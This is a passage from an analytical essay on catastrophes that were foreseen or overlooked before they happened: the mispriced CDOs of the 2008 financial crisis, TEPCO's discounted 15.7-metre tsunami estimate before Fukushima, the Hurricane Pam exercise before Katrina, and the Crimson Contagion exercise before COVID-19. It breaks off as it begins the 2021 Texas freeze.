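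Lehman's analysts had warned that a meltdown would bring massive losses on all but the highest-rated tranches. By their own figures, a CDO made from the lower-rated tranches had at least a 5% chance of ruin, like the senior tranche in the 100-bond pool with a housing bust. Fitch, one of the rating agencies, put the ten-year default rate of AAA corporate bonds at 0.19%. Anyone who compared these two numbers would have seen that the CDO ratings could not be right.

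Few people did so, apparently because different people worked on the two products. Mortgage analysts modelled individual loans and could ask what each borrower would do if prices fell. CDO analysts started from the tranches and estimated their correlation from past market data, such as the price of insurance against default on BBB tranches. That method had worked well for company bonds, but the data covered no nationwide fall in house prices, so the estimated correlations were low.

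UBS was issuing and investing in CDOs made of BBB subprime tranches at the same time as its own mortgage analysts were warning, in published reports, that a slight fall in prices would make such tranches worthless. By June 2008 UBS had lost $38.2 billion.

Coval and colleagues used a simulation to show how much the second round of packaging magnifies an error. They built a CDO from the middle tranches of 40 pools, each with 100 bonds that had a 5% chance of default. When they raised that chance to 10%, the senior tranches of the original pools lost about 0.01% of their expected value, while a middle tranche of the CDO that had been rated AAA at 5% lost half of its expected value.

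### Optimism or bad incentives

Economists disagree about why the people who made and bought these securities gave so little weight to a fall in house prices. Foote and colleagues think that most of them believed prices would keep rising, as people have in other bubbles. Two facts count against the popular alternative, that insiders knew the loans were bad and passed them on to ignorant outsiders. Issuers told investors which loans had no proof of income, and the insiders also lost heavily. Citigroup, UBS and Merrill Lynch together lost about $118 billion by June 2008, and executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put their own money into two of its hedge funds that failed in 2007.

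The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gave much more weight to incentives. Bankers, CDO managers and rating agencies earned fees on the volume of deals, regardless of how the bonds later performed. Chris Ricciardi, who had run Merrill Lynch's CDO desk, told the commission that he did not track how CDOs performed after underwriting them. Michael Lamont, a former co-head of CDOs at Deutsche Bank, said it was not his job to decide whether the rating agencies' models had the right assumptions.

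The insiders' losses are stronger evidence against a deliberate swindle than against bad incentives, since a bank can lose billions on deals for which its staff have already collected their bonuses. Foote and colleagues cite a study that offers better evidence of sincere optimism. It found that managers in the securitization business were no less likely than other people to buy a house at the peak, a purchase that their bonuses gave them no reason to make.

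Gerardi and colleagues tested the related idea that lenders had simply become careless. They found that the average loan from 2006 defaulted more often than even the riskiest category of loans from 2004, so a shift towards riskier types of loan can't explain most of the increase. Falling house prices are the most obvious explanation for the rest. They concede that their models often underpredict defaults, perhaps because lenders lowered their standards in ways that the data don't record. They also found that borrowers had taken on more debt in ways that were hard for investors to see. This doesn't fit well with Foote and colleagues' picture of well-informed investors, although Gerardi and Willen worked on both papers.

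The two explanations may also be connected. The commission argued that demand from CDOs let lenders sell more mortgages, and easier credit could have pushed up the house prices that people were optimistic about. Foote and colleagues answer that CDOs, loans without proof of income and the resale of mortgages had all existed for years before the boom, so they can't explain why it began when it did. That is a fair point about timing, but these practices could still have made the boom bigger.

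Optimism seems the better explanation for the original mortgage bonds. Incentives probably mattered more for the CDOs, and Foote and colleagues acknowledge that UBS's mortgage analysts may have had no reason to speak up, or may have spoken up and been ignored.

MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, describe how such incentives affected the banks' modellers. Before the crisis, they asked five modellers about the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, and even the fifth admitted that it tended to underestimate extreme events. To match market prices, modellers had to enter a different correlation for each tranche of the same CDO, which should not be necessary if the model is right.

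Nearly all of them kept using it. A trader who used the same model as the bank's accountants could record a deal's entire expected profit on the day of the trade and earn a bonus on it. Using an unusual model, however good, put that bonus at risk, so the known flaws went unaddressed. But fixing them would not necessarily have saved the subprime CDOs, because the modellers' complaints were mostly technical and few of those that MacKenzie and Spears report concerned housing.

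### What the loss forecasts left out

Even a perfect forecast of mortgage losses would have missed much of what happened in 2008, because it would not have covered how those losses affect banks that bought mortgages with borrowed money.

At the end of 2007 Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion in capital and $383.6 billion in liabilities, so a 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital. The commission found that it was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. Lenders who had doubts about Bear could decline to renew their loans the next morning, even if no mortgage had defaulted. A bank that loses its overnight loans has to sell assets quickly, which pushes down their price and weakens every other bank that owns the same assets.

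Many banks owned the same assets. Securities firms held about $130 billion of CDOs and commercial banks another $90 billion, even though selling mortgages as bonds should have spread the risk widely. They had often kept the most senior tranches because these seemed the safest. The commission wrote that officials "thought risk had been diversified when, in fact, it had been concentrated". Once the losses began, people knew that they ran to hundreds of billions of dollars but not which firms had them. Foote and colleagues compare the banks to used cars with broken odometers, which nobody will buy at a normal price.

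AIG got into trouble by selling credit default swaps, contracts that insured investors against the failure of their CDOs. Many of these contracts required AIG to post cash collateral when the market price of a CDO fell or when a rating agency downgraded AIG. AIG could therefore run out of money before the CDOs had defaulted, which a model of default risk would not show. The commission criticised AIG's senior managers for not knowing the terms of $79 billion of these derivatives, though the lawyers who drafted the contracts presumably knew them.

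People had warned of trouble, mostly in broad terms, but none of the warnings below described a run on the banks' overnight funding. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, said repeatedly that markets were not pricing risk properly, and the Bank of England gave similar warnings in its Financial Stability Reports. According to The Rumpus' *Copula Mori* (2009), The Wall Street Journal ran a story as early as 2005 about the copula and the investors who had lost money because of it. James Grant, a market commentator, wrote that mortgage lending would suffer if the CDOs stopped buying.

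Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, came much closer. In August 2005, at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, he argued that banks were keeping some of the worst risks they created. He warned that if losses came and nobody knew where they were, banks might stop lending to each other and a full-blown crisis could follow. Several of the eminent economists in the audience dismissed his argument.

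Bank runs were a familiar danger. Panics had hit American banks throughout the nineteenth century, and Congress had responded with a central bank and deposit insurance. By 2007, lending outside ordinary banks was comparable in size to lending by them, but it lacked those protections. The banks' loss forecasts did not include a run on an investment bank's overnight funding, though at least one prominent economist had pointed to the danger.

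Regulators had not understood this. In the summer of 2007, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Treasury secretary Henry Paulson assured the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages would be contained. When the Bear Stearns hedge funds collapsed that June, the Federal Reserve considered them "relatively unique", though many other funds had made the same investments.

### The American and British verdicts

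According to Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*, Bernanke later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that regulators could never have anticipated the "perfect storm" that had struck. The commission concluded instead that the crisis was avoidable, and blamed human action and inaction, "not [...] Mother Nature or computer models gone haywire". It warned that there would be another such crisis if people believed "the refrain that no one could have seen this coming".

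Its prime example was the Federal Reserve, which had the power to set prudent standards for mortgage lending but did not use it. The Securities and Exchange Commission could have required the big investment banks to hold more capital but did not. By this account, regulators left the pathway largely unaddressed. Three commissioners, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, dissented jointly.

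Queen Elizabeth II asked on a visit to the London School of Economics in November 2008 why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy held a forum on her question, and Besley and Hennessy sent her a summary, *The Global Financial Crisis* (2009). It described the oversight as principally "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the system as a whole.

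The two verdicts have much in common. Besley and Hennessy told the Queen that "many people did foresee the crisis", though not its exact form, timing and ferocity. The commission found that senior officials had not recognised that a housing bust could threaten the entire financial system. Both accounts describe ignored warnings and a failure to see how the parts of the financial system fitted together. They differ mainly in which of these they treat as the cause.

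The commission had better evidence, because it interviewed participants and collected documents and emails, whereas the letter summarises a single day's discussion. Officials from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority took part in that discussion. These bodies were responsible for preventing such a crisis, so blaming a collective failure of imagination suited their officials. A rival letter, the Progressive Economics Forum's *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009), called the phrase "tendentious" and blamed an economics profession that had grown arrogant and closed-minded.

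Besley and Hennessy also set too strict a standard for foresight when they stressed that nobody had predicted the crisis's exact form and timing. A regulator could see that a bank with 3% capital should not fund mortgage securities with overnight loans, even without knowing when a crisis would come. Their point about the system as a whole is more persuasive. One British bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but they studied particular loans and products, and no single authority was responsible for assessing the combined risk.

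After a second forum in December 2009, Besley and Hennessy wrote to the Queen again, quoting a more specific account of the British failure. According to that account, the Financial Services Authority had focused for much of the decade on how firms conducted their business, and the Treasury had failed to bring everything together. The Bank of England had concentrated on monetary policy and reduced its financial stability staff.

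## The Fukushima accident and the tsunami estimates that preceded it

At 2:46 pm on 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. It was the largest ever recorded there, and the tsunami that followed killed more than 15,000 people. At Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the water set off the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl in 1986.

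Lehman's "meltdown" scenario was milder than the fall in house prices that followed, but TEPCO had a much more accurate forecast. In 2008 its engineers received a calculation in which a tsunami reached 15.7 metres at the station, where reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. In 2011 the tsunami reached 14 to 15 metres over much of the site.

### How the reactors lost their cooling

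Three of the station's six reactors, units 1, 2 and 3, were running that afternoon. Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, describe what happened to them:

1. The reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake hit. That stopped the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel kept producing heat, so the fuel still needed cooling.
2. The earthquake cut all six power lines from the grid. The emergency diesel generators started, and cooling continued.
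3. About 45 minutes later the tsunami arrived. It destroyed the seawater pumps, which carried heat from the reactors to the ocean and also cooled most of the diesel generators. All but one of the generators failed.
4. The water swamped the switchgear that would have let workers connect an outside supply. It also disabled the backup batteries of units 1 and 2. Those of unit 3 lasted about 30 hours.
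5. Without cooling, the water around the fuel boiled away and the fuel melted. The damage began three or four hours after the earthquake in unit 1, after about 43 hours in unit 3 and after about 77 hours in unit 2.

The overheated fuel also produced hydrogen, which exploded in the reactor buildings. Operators could do little about any of this. In the control room shared by units 1 and 2, they had no working instruments for almost three hours, and they took batteries from their own cars to get readings.

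Most of the generators were in basements. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, call this placement "incomprehensible" and think it doomed the plant. The one generator that kept working belonged to unit 6, which stood three metres higher, and workers also used it to power unit 5.

### Estimates from 3.1 to 15.7 metres

The coast at Fukushima Daiichi was originally a bluff about 30 metres high. TEPCO cut it down to 10 metres, which made it easier to bring in equipment and pump up seawater, and put the buildings closer to bedrock. It placed the seawater pumps lower still, at 4 metres. Over the next four decades its estimates of the highest tsunami changed several times:

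| Date | Height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Original licence | 3.1 m | The wave that reached Fukushima from Chile in 1960 |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | A method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers |
| February 2008 | 7.7 m or more | A rough allowance for an earthquake near the Japan Trench |
| Spring 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | The 1896 Sanriku earthquake, moved south to the sea off Fukushima |
| 2008 | 8.7–9.2 m | A model of the Jogan tsunami of 869 |
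| 2009 | 6.1 m | Newer data on the seabed and tides |
| 11 March 2011 | 13.1 m just offshore, 14–15 m over much of the site | Reconstruction after the event |

The jump in 2008 goes back to a disagreement between two expert bodies in 2002. That February, the Society of Civil Engineers published a method that assumed no major *tsunami earthquake* would happen off Fukushima. (A tsunami earthquake raises a higher wave than its magnitude would suggest. One off Sanriku, further north, killed 22,000 people in 1896.) In July, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion announced that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima.

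TEPCO used the engineers' method until the government revised its seismic guidelines in 2006 and told utilities to recheck their plants. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter in a ten-year review of the accident, uses evidence from later trials to reconstruct what followed. By about December 2007, TEPCO's civil engineers had decided to adopt the headquarters' view. They commissioned a subsidiary to calculate the tsunami that would result if the 1896 earthquake were placed off Fukushima.

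According to the Tokyo High Court's 2025 judgment in a suit by TEPCO's shareholders, the calculated tsunami height of 15.7 metres applied to the southern edge of the site. Directly in front of units 1 to 4, the calculated height was 9.3 metres, just below the level of the ground they stood on. But water coming over the southern edge would still have flooded their buildings.

On 10 June 2008 the engineers presented these figures to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. The height astonished everyone from outside their group. A wall on the site would have to rise about 10 metres above ground that was already 10 metres above sea level. One of Muto's managers, Kazuhiko Yamashita, later told prosecutors that he thought it "unrealistic" to prepare for a tsunami that high.

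On 31 July Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the headquarters' assessment, and to keep the existing design height until the society had finished. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, testified that he "lost heart" at the decision. His group's manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw it as "buying time".

### The tsunami of 869

Acton and Hibbs wrote in 2012 that the 2008 simulations assumed a repeat of the Jogan earthquake of 869. Trial evidence that came out later shows that the 15.7-metre figure was based on the 1896 earthquake, and that TEPCO had modelled Jogan separately. The Jogan evidence still mattered because it was the best evidence that a very large tsunami had already struck this coast.

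A 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis listed the Jogan tsunami as one of the most intense in Japan's history and cited 19 studies of it. Researchers later found layers of sediment suggesting that huge tsunamis had flooded the region about once every thousand years. TEPCO searched for such deposits near the plant. Synolakis and Kânoğlu found two accounts of the result. In one, the company found nothing. In the other, it found deposits north of the plant and dismissed them. A Japanese seismologist on the investigation committee pointed out that there would be no record of great damage at the plant site because there had been a high cliff there.

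TEPCO's handling of the tsunami estimates in the months before the accident looks bad. At an international symposium in November 2010, it presented 5.7 metres as the highest water level to expect. At a meeting on 3 March 2011, its staff asked officials preparing a new edition of the headquarters' assessment to change wording that could suggest Jogan-type earthquakes had happened repeatedly. The officials' revised draft of 8 March said there was not enough data to tell whether they had. TEPCO did not tell its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), about the 2008 simulations until 7 March, four days before the earthquake.

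### TEPCO's case for waiting

TEPCO's spokesman defended the company in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, saying that the 2008 work was a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". A wave source model specifies which part of the seabed moves, and how far. There was no record of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima on which to base such a model, so the modellers had used one from Sanriku. On Jogan, TEPCO said that Kenji Satake, a leading researcher, wanted more surveys before anyone applied his analysis to the plant.

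This defence is stronger than it sounds. Before the headquarters published its assessment in 2002, the Cabinet Office's disaster-prevention staff objected that it extended the danger to places with no record of such earthquakes. They would have preferred the headquarters not to publish it. The headquarters itself graded its confidence in the earthquake's location and probability as C, on a scale from A to D. When the Society of Civil Engineers polled experts in 2004, the seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench and 0.4 to the view that none would happen off Fukushima.

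TEPCO also had a December 2004 estimate from consultants that a 10-metre tsunami would reach unit 4 slightly less than once in 100,000 years. The consultants gave the two views equal weight, so fully adopting the headquarters' view could at most have doubled that frequency. Acton and Hibbs say international best practice is to protect plants against events expected as rarely as once in 10,000 years, but by TEPCO's figures a 10-metre tsunami was rarer than that.

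But the High Court noted that the method behind such figures was still at the research stage, and the sediment suggested a much higher risk. A tsunami that comes once in 1,000 years has about a 4% chance of occurring at least once in 40 years of operation, compared with 0.04% for one that comes once in 100,000 years. The 4% figure is probably too high, because not every tsunami in the sediment would have topped 10 metres at the plant, but it is still hard to see how anyone could have been confident of 0.04%.

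The managers had no better science to justify setting aside the headquarters' assessment. Yamashita admitted to prosecutors that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department, told investigators that "academics can say it's possible as much as they like", but this was not a basis for design. He also described himself as almost an amateur in the field. Okuyama accepts that managers may overrule engineers after weighing costs and other considerations, but thinks they must first understand the technical judgment.

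Synolakis and Kânoğlu reject the demand for a local wave source. They argue that with a record this short, the usual practice is to assume that the largest known earthquake could strike anywhere along the same coast. This assumption would have raised TEPCO's design earthquake from magnitude 7.5 to at least 8.2.

Their best example is the Onagawa plant, further north and closer to the earthquake. When its owner was preparing to build in 1968, a committee estimated from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 that the highest wave would be about 3 metres. The committee also knew about Jogan and a tsunami of 1611, but not how high either had been at the site, and the company chose a ground level of 14.8 metres. In 2011 the wave at Onagawa was about 13 metres high, much the same as at Fukushima Daiichi, and the plant survived. Its planners had a stronger local reason for caution, since the records of Jogan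 describe damage around Sendai, which is much nearer to Onagawa, but they acted on it without an agreed model.

TEPCO's forecast was also right partly by luck. The calculation assumed an earthquake like that of 1896, which the headquarters put at magnitude 8.2. The 2011 earthquake released many times more energy, and few seismologists had expected it. In January 2011 the headquarters was still giving a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within 30 years off Miyagi, the prefecture north of Fukushima. The calculation assumed the wrong earthquake but got the height of the water about right, which was what mattered for protecting a basement.

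### "Beyond assumptions"

After the accident, TEPCO described the tsunami as *soteigai*, "beyond assumptions". In its June 2012 investigation report, it concluded that its employees had never imagined such an earthquake and tsunami and "could not possibly have imagined it". A month later, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, concluded instead that the accident was man-made and that those responsible could have foreseen it.

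The ambiguity of *soteigai* helped TEPCO. Engineers also use *sotei* for the conditions a design has to withstand. In that sense the wave was beyond TEPCO's assumptions, since it was more than twice the design height. But TEPCO's managers had chosen those assumptions and left out the 15.7-metre estimate. As a claim about what people could imagine, the word is fair for a magnitude 9 earthquake but false for a tsunami that floods the site.

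Some people inside TEPCO found the 2012 report embarrassing. Takafumi Anegawa, a nuclear engineer whom the company had recalled from its electric vehicle department, thought TEPCO could never run reactors again if it showed no more remorse than that. His team's more critical account came out in March 2013. According to Okuyama, the corporate planning and public affairs departments fought it because any admission of a man-made disaster would "sell out" former managers who might face lawsuits. So TEPCO had a legal motive for saying that nobody could have imagined the tsunami, whether or not its staff believed it.

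The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report put less stress on individual decisions. It said a major factor was the widespread belief in Japan that such an accident was unthinkable, and it faulted the regulators and government for not challenging that belief. A forecast of 15.7 metres did exist, though the belief may explain why it did not alarm more people.

### What the courts decided

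Japanese judges have considered whether TEPCO or the state could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site, and whether acting on the forecast would have prevented the accident. News reports often treat these as one question.

In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to compensate evacuees, because regulation might not have prevented the accident. The majority assumed that the state would have made TEPCO build a seawall designed for the tsunami calculated in 2008, and thought that the real tsunami would have got past it. They held that even with regulation an accident would "still be a substantial possibility", in a translation by JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. ABC News' *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022) incorrectly described the ruling as a finding that nobody could have foreseen such a tsunami. Justice Mamoru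 Miura dissented. A statement by the union federation Zenroren (2022) quotes him as finding it "highly possible" that serious work by TEPCO and NISA would have averted the accident.

Lower courts have followed the majority. In January 2024, the Tokyo High Court held that the state was not liable, whether or not the headquarters' assessment had made the tsunami foreseeable, according to a summary in the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024). It did find that officials could not have foreseen a tsunami above site level from an earthquake the size of Jogan. The Supreme Court made this ruling and seven other high court rulings final on 22 January 2026, according to the education ministry's *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026).

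Two later rulings also found the state not liable. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court held that regulation would hardly have prevented the accident, according to 张 (2026), *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The Sendai High Court ruled for the state on 16 October, according to *故郷きれいにして返せ* (2026), an article in しんぶん赤旗, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. The plaintiffs in both cases said they would appeal.

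Courts have often ordered TEPCO itself to pay evacuees, but these orders are not evidence of what it could have foreseen, because Japanese law requires a nuclear operator to pay compensation for an accident even if it was not at fault.

The cases against individual executives did depend on foresight. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two colleagues, Tsunehisa Katsumata and Ichiro Takekuro, of criminal negligence, and an appeal court agreed. Katsumata died in October 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals on 5 March 2025, ending the only criminal case over the accident. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, the law professor 前田 (2025) thought the decision was predictable from earlier case law on negligence.

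In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives in the shareholders' suit to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, then about $97 billion. It found the headquarters' assessment "scientifically credible", in the words of JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. The Tokyo High Court reversed the order on 6 June 2025, deciding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami clearly enough to have a legal duty to act. The judges did not regard the predictions as "pressing data" that called for immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

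The pathway was nevertheless listed before the accident. The High Court's judgment describes the meeting at which Muto heard the figure of 15.707 metres, but the judges found that the warning was not firm enough to make executives personally liable for trillions of yen. A careful planner can reasonably act on much weaker evidence than such liability requires.

### Keeping the power supply dry

The Supreme Court's point about the seawall is reasonable. Engineers size and place a wall for a particular wave. In the 2008 calculation, the water came over the edges of the site and stayed just below ground level in front of units 1 to 4. In 2011, the sea was about 13 metres high before it reached the shore, so a wall that protected only the edges would have failed.

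A generator on high ground keeps working whether the wave comes from the south or the east, and whether the cause is an earthquake like the one in 1896, a much larger one or a storm. A storm surge flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in France in 1999, after which European operators strengthened their defences. Acton and Hibbs think TEPCO should have learned from this. They recommend moving generators and batteries uphill or into watertight bunkers, with watertight connections to the reactors' safety systems. They say the plant also needed protected seawater pumps or another way to remove heat, because electricity alone would not have cooled the reactors.

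What happened at the Tokai-2 plant, about 100 miles south, was close to an experiment in flood protection. The plant's owner had walled off two pits containing seawater pumps and was sealing the gaps where pipes entered them. When the tsunami came, workers had finished sealing only one pit. The other flooded, which disabled one of the plant's three diesel generators, but the sealed pit stayed dry, so the other two kept working.

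TEPCO had considered similar measures. Slides for a February 2008 meeting of its top executives proposed sealing doors and pipe openings and putting the seawater pumps inside a building, but the High Court found that the meeting approved nothing. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the District Court noted that some rooms at Fukushima Daiichi were already watertight.

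The engineers gave a practical reason for making no progress. When Sakai asked another manager about countermeasures in July 2009, the manager replied that manufacturers could hardly design for an undetermined water level. That is true of a watertight door, which has to withstand a certain pressure, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving every generator near sea level when the remaining bluff was about 30 metres high.

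Protecting the power supply in this way works even against floods that nobody has modelled, but it would not help if an earthquake broke the cooling pipes.

### Discounted by managers, unaddressed by engineers

TEPCO had the pathway in its files from 2008, if the pathway is described as a tsunami that rises above the site and floods the reactor buildings. Muto, Yoshida and Yamashita discounted it because they thought it too speculative to design for. The civil engineers believed that TEPCO would eventually have to build defences. They proposed measures in 2008 and a joint working group in 2009, but their superiors accepted neither, so from the engineers' point of view the pathway was unaddressed. "Discounted" is the better label for the company as a whole because the managers had the authority.

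Synolakis and Kânoğlu do identify one part of the accident that may have been unlisted, writing that the almost simultaneous loss of the generators and the batteries "simply had not been imagined". Part of the explanation may be that the work was divided between specialists, as it was between the mortgage and CDO analysts at the banks. TEPCO's tsunami specialists knew how high the water could rise but were not familiar with what it would do to a reactor, and they mostly thought of walls and breakwaters. The reactor engineers knew what the equipment did but took the tsunami less seriously. Someone with the 15.7-metre figure and a plan of the basements could have worked out that both power supplies were in danger, without knowing anything about the earthquake that would cause the flood.

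## Catastrophes described in advance, and some that nobody described

In each of the three cases so far, somebody had described most of what later went wrong. Other disasters are notorious because officials had rehearsed them or knew them from experience. In a few accidents, the experts had missed the mechanism.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, about 300 officials spent eight days in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, planning for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise. In the scenario, a slow Category 3 hurricane (the middle of a five-step scale) pushed water over the levees around New Orleans and flooded the city to depths of 10 to 20 feet. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina came ashore, also at Category 3. Knabb, Rhome and Brown report in *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina* that it flooded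 about 80% of the city to depths of up to 20 feet.

*Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006), testimony to a Senate committee, compared the projections with the results. Beriwal's company designed the exercise and so had an interest in it looking accurate, but most of the figures are easy to check. The Katrina death toll below is the later count by Knabb and colleagues, which covers every state the storm hit.

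| | Hurricane Pam | Hurricane Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| People in public shelters before landfall | Over 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| People in Louisiana without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Buildings destroyed | 233,986 | 250,000 homes |
| Share of people who left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths | 61,290 | 1,392 |

The projected death toll was 44 times too high, and the evacuation explains only part of that. On Pam's figures, about 5% of the people who stayed behind would die. If 80–90% of the region's 1.9 million residents and tourists had left, that rate would still have meant roughly 10,000 to 19,000 deaths. So the exercise predicted the flood well but the death toll poorly, though overestimating deaths gave officials more reason to prepare.

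Officials were slow to prepare for a major hurricane in New Orleans. The chapter *Hurricane Pam* in the Senate's report on Katrina traces the planning project back to 1998, when Hurricane Georges narrowly missed the city. Louisiana asked FEMA for money in August 2000 and got no response. A contractor started work in 2001, but budget problems and FEMA's new homeland security duties delayed it. When money arrived in March 2004, the state had to spend it within six months, so the planners held the exercise first and tried to write the plan from its results. To cut costs, they dropped several topics, including evacuation before landfall. FEMA then postponed a follow-up session because it could not find $15,000 for travel.

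In July 2005 participants finally turned to transport. They calculated that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in place 50 hours before landfall, and judged this part of the planning "less than 10% done". No level of government arranged the buses. When Katrina came, rescuers followed the Pam plan and took people by boat and helicopter to the nearest high ground. Many of those people then waited there for days without food or water because no transport came to collect them.

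Michael Brown, FEMA's director, was "almost sure" that the White House had never received the report on the exercise, according to the Sun Journal (2005). But the president's deputy national security adviser had gone to New Orleans in November 2003 for a detailed briefing on the danger and had reported back.

### How the water got in

Pam was an exercise in coping with a flood. The Army Corps of Engineers was responsible for preventing one, and it had designed the levees for a storm expected once in 200 to 300 years. By that standard, the chance of at least one stronger storm in the 40 years before Katrina was roughly 13% to 18%. The House of Representatives' report, *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), mentions that the Corps had discussed studying stronger levees but never began a formal study. The Corps had also had a plan since August 2000 for pumping the city dry after a storm overtopped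 the levees and perhaps breached them.

In the eastern districts, the water did come over the top of the levees. But much of the city centre flooded because walls along two drainage canals gave way before the water reached their tops. At the 17th Street Canal, rising water pushed the wall away from its earth bank and poured into the gap, and then a weak layer of clay underneath slid. A task force set up by the Corps found that the original designers had not anticipated this. Raymond Seed and Robert Bea, members of an independent investigation team, disagreed. According to the Senate chapter *Why the New Orleans Levees Failed*, they pointed out that the Corps had built and tested a model of such a wall in 1985, and they thought the test had predicted exactly this sort of failure.

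Arranging buses did not require knowing how the water would get in, but designing the wall did. The pathway may therefore have been unlisted for the designers, even though their own organisation had run a test that revealed it.

The Corps had wanted to put floodgates in the canals, a remedy that did not depend on the clay, and Seed thought they might have prevented the three main breaches. The local board that pumped rainwater out of the city objected because it feared it could not pump through gates, so the Corps had to build walls instead.

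The title of the House report, "A Failure of Initiative", plays on the 9/11 Commission's phrase "failure of imagination". "Failure of initiative" describes the flood as a whole better, because the pathway was left unaddressed.

### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, travellers carried a new influenza out of China, and doctors in Chicago detected the first American case. The projected toll was 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead, according to *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a New York Times article reprinted by Pulse Uganda.

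Reported American deaths from COVID-19 passed 586,000 in May 2021 and a million a year later. The exercise's estimate was closer than Pam's, but the match is partly luck. Exercise designers choose a severity that will strain the participants, and this exercise used a different virus.

What the participants learned about their own organisations was more useful. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) sets out these problems:

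- HHS was supposed to lead the federal response but had no way to give tasks to other departments.
- It would need more than $10 billion at once for vaccines and supplies, and had no fund of that size.
- American factories could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and imports would run short because every other country would want them too.

HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of these lessons. But it had very little time to act, too little for anyone to build a mask industry. The last exercise ended on 16 August 2019, and the head of preparedness at HHS signed the report's covering message on 9 December, about three weeks before China reported an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan.

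HHS had set up the exercises because of problems it had during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks, so the neglect is easier to blame on earlier years. Eric Holdeman, a former emergency manager for King County, Washington, likened Crimson Contagion to Hurricane Pam and complained that "lessons learned" are nearly always "lessons observed".

### The wrong virus

Crimson Contagion's virus was an influenza, whereas COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus. In Britain, this mismatch became a main criticism of the government's preparations. Heather Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, said the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). The inquiry found that officials had planned only for influenza, and that better preparation might have reduced deaths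 and economic damage (The Independent, *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*).

This could be called a failure of imagination, but avoiding it would have taken very little imagination. SARS, also caused by a coronavirus, had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, and a pandemic of some kind was widely expected. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) cites expert evidence that the next pandemic is not a question of "if" either.

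Preparing for the wrong virus mattered more for some precautions than for others. Masks, spare hospital beds and emergency money help against both influenza and coronaviruses, but stockpiled influenza drugs and vaccines are useless against a coronavirus. A less detailed plan, for "a new virus that spreads through the air", would have served Britain better than its plan for influenza. The designers of the New Orleans floodwalls had the opposite problem, since they needed a more detailed description of the danger than they had.

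COVID-19 is a mixed case. A respiratory virus pandemic was a pathway to catastrophe that had gone unaddressed on both sides of the Atlantic. Other people had described the possibility of a coronavirus pandemic in particular, but Britain's pandemic plans left it out.

### The Texas freeze

Texas's warning came from an earlier, smaller version of the disaster rather than from an exercise. In February 2011 cold weather stopped many of the state's power plants and caused blackouts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that writes rules for the grid, investigated and recommended that owners prepare their plants for winter.

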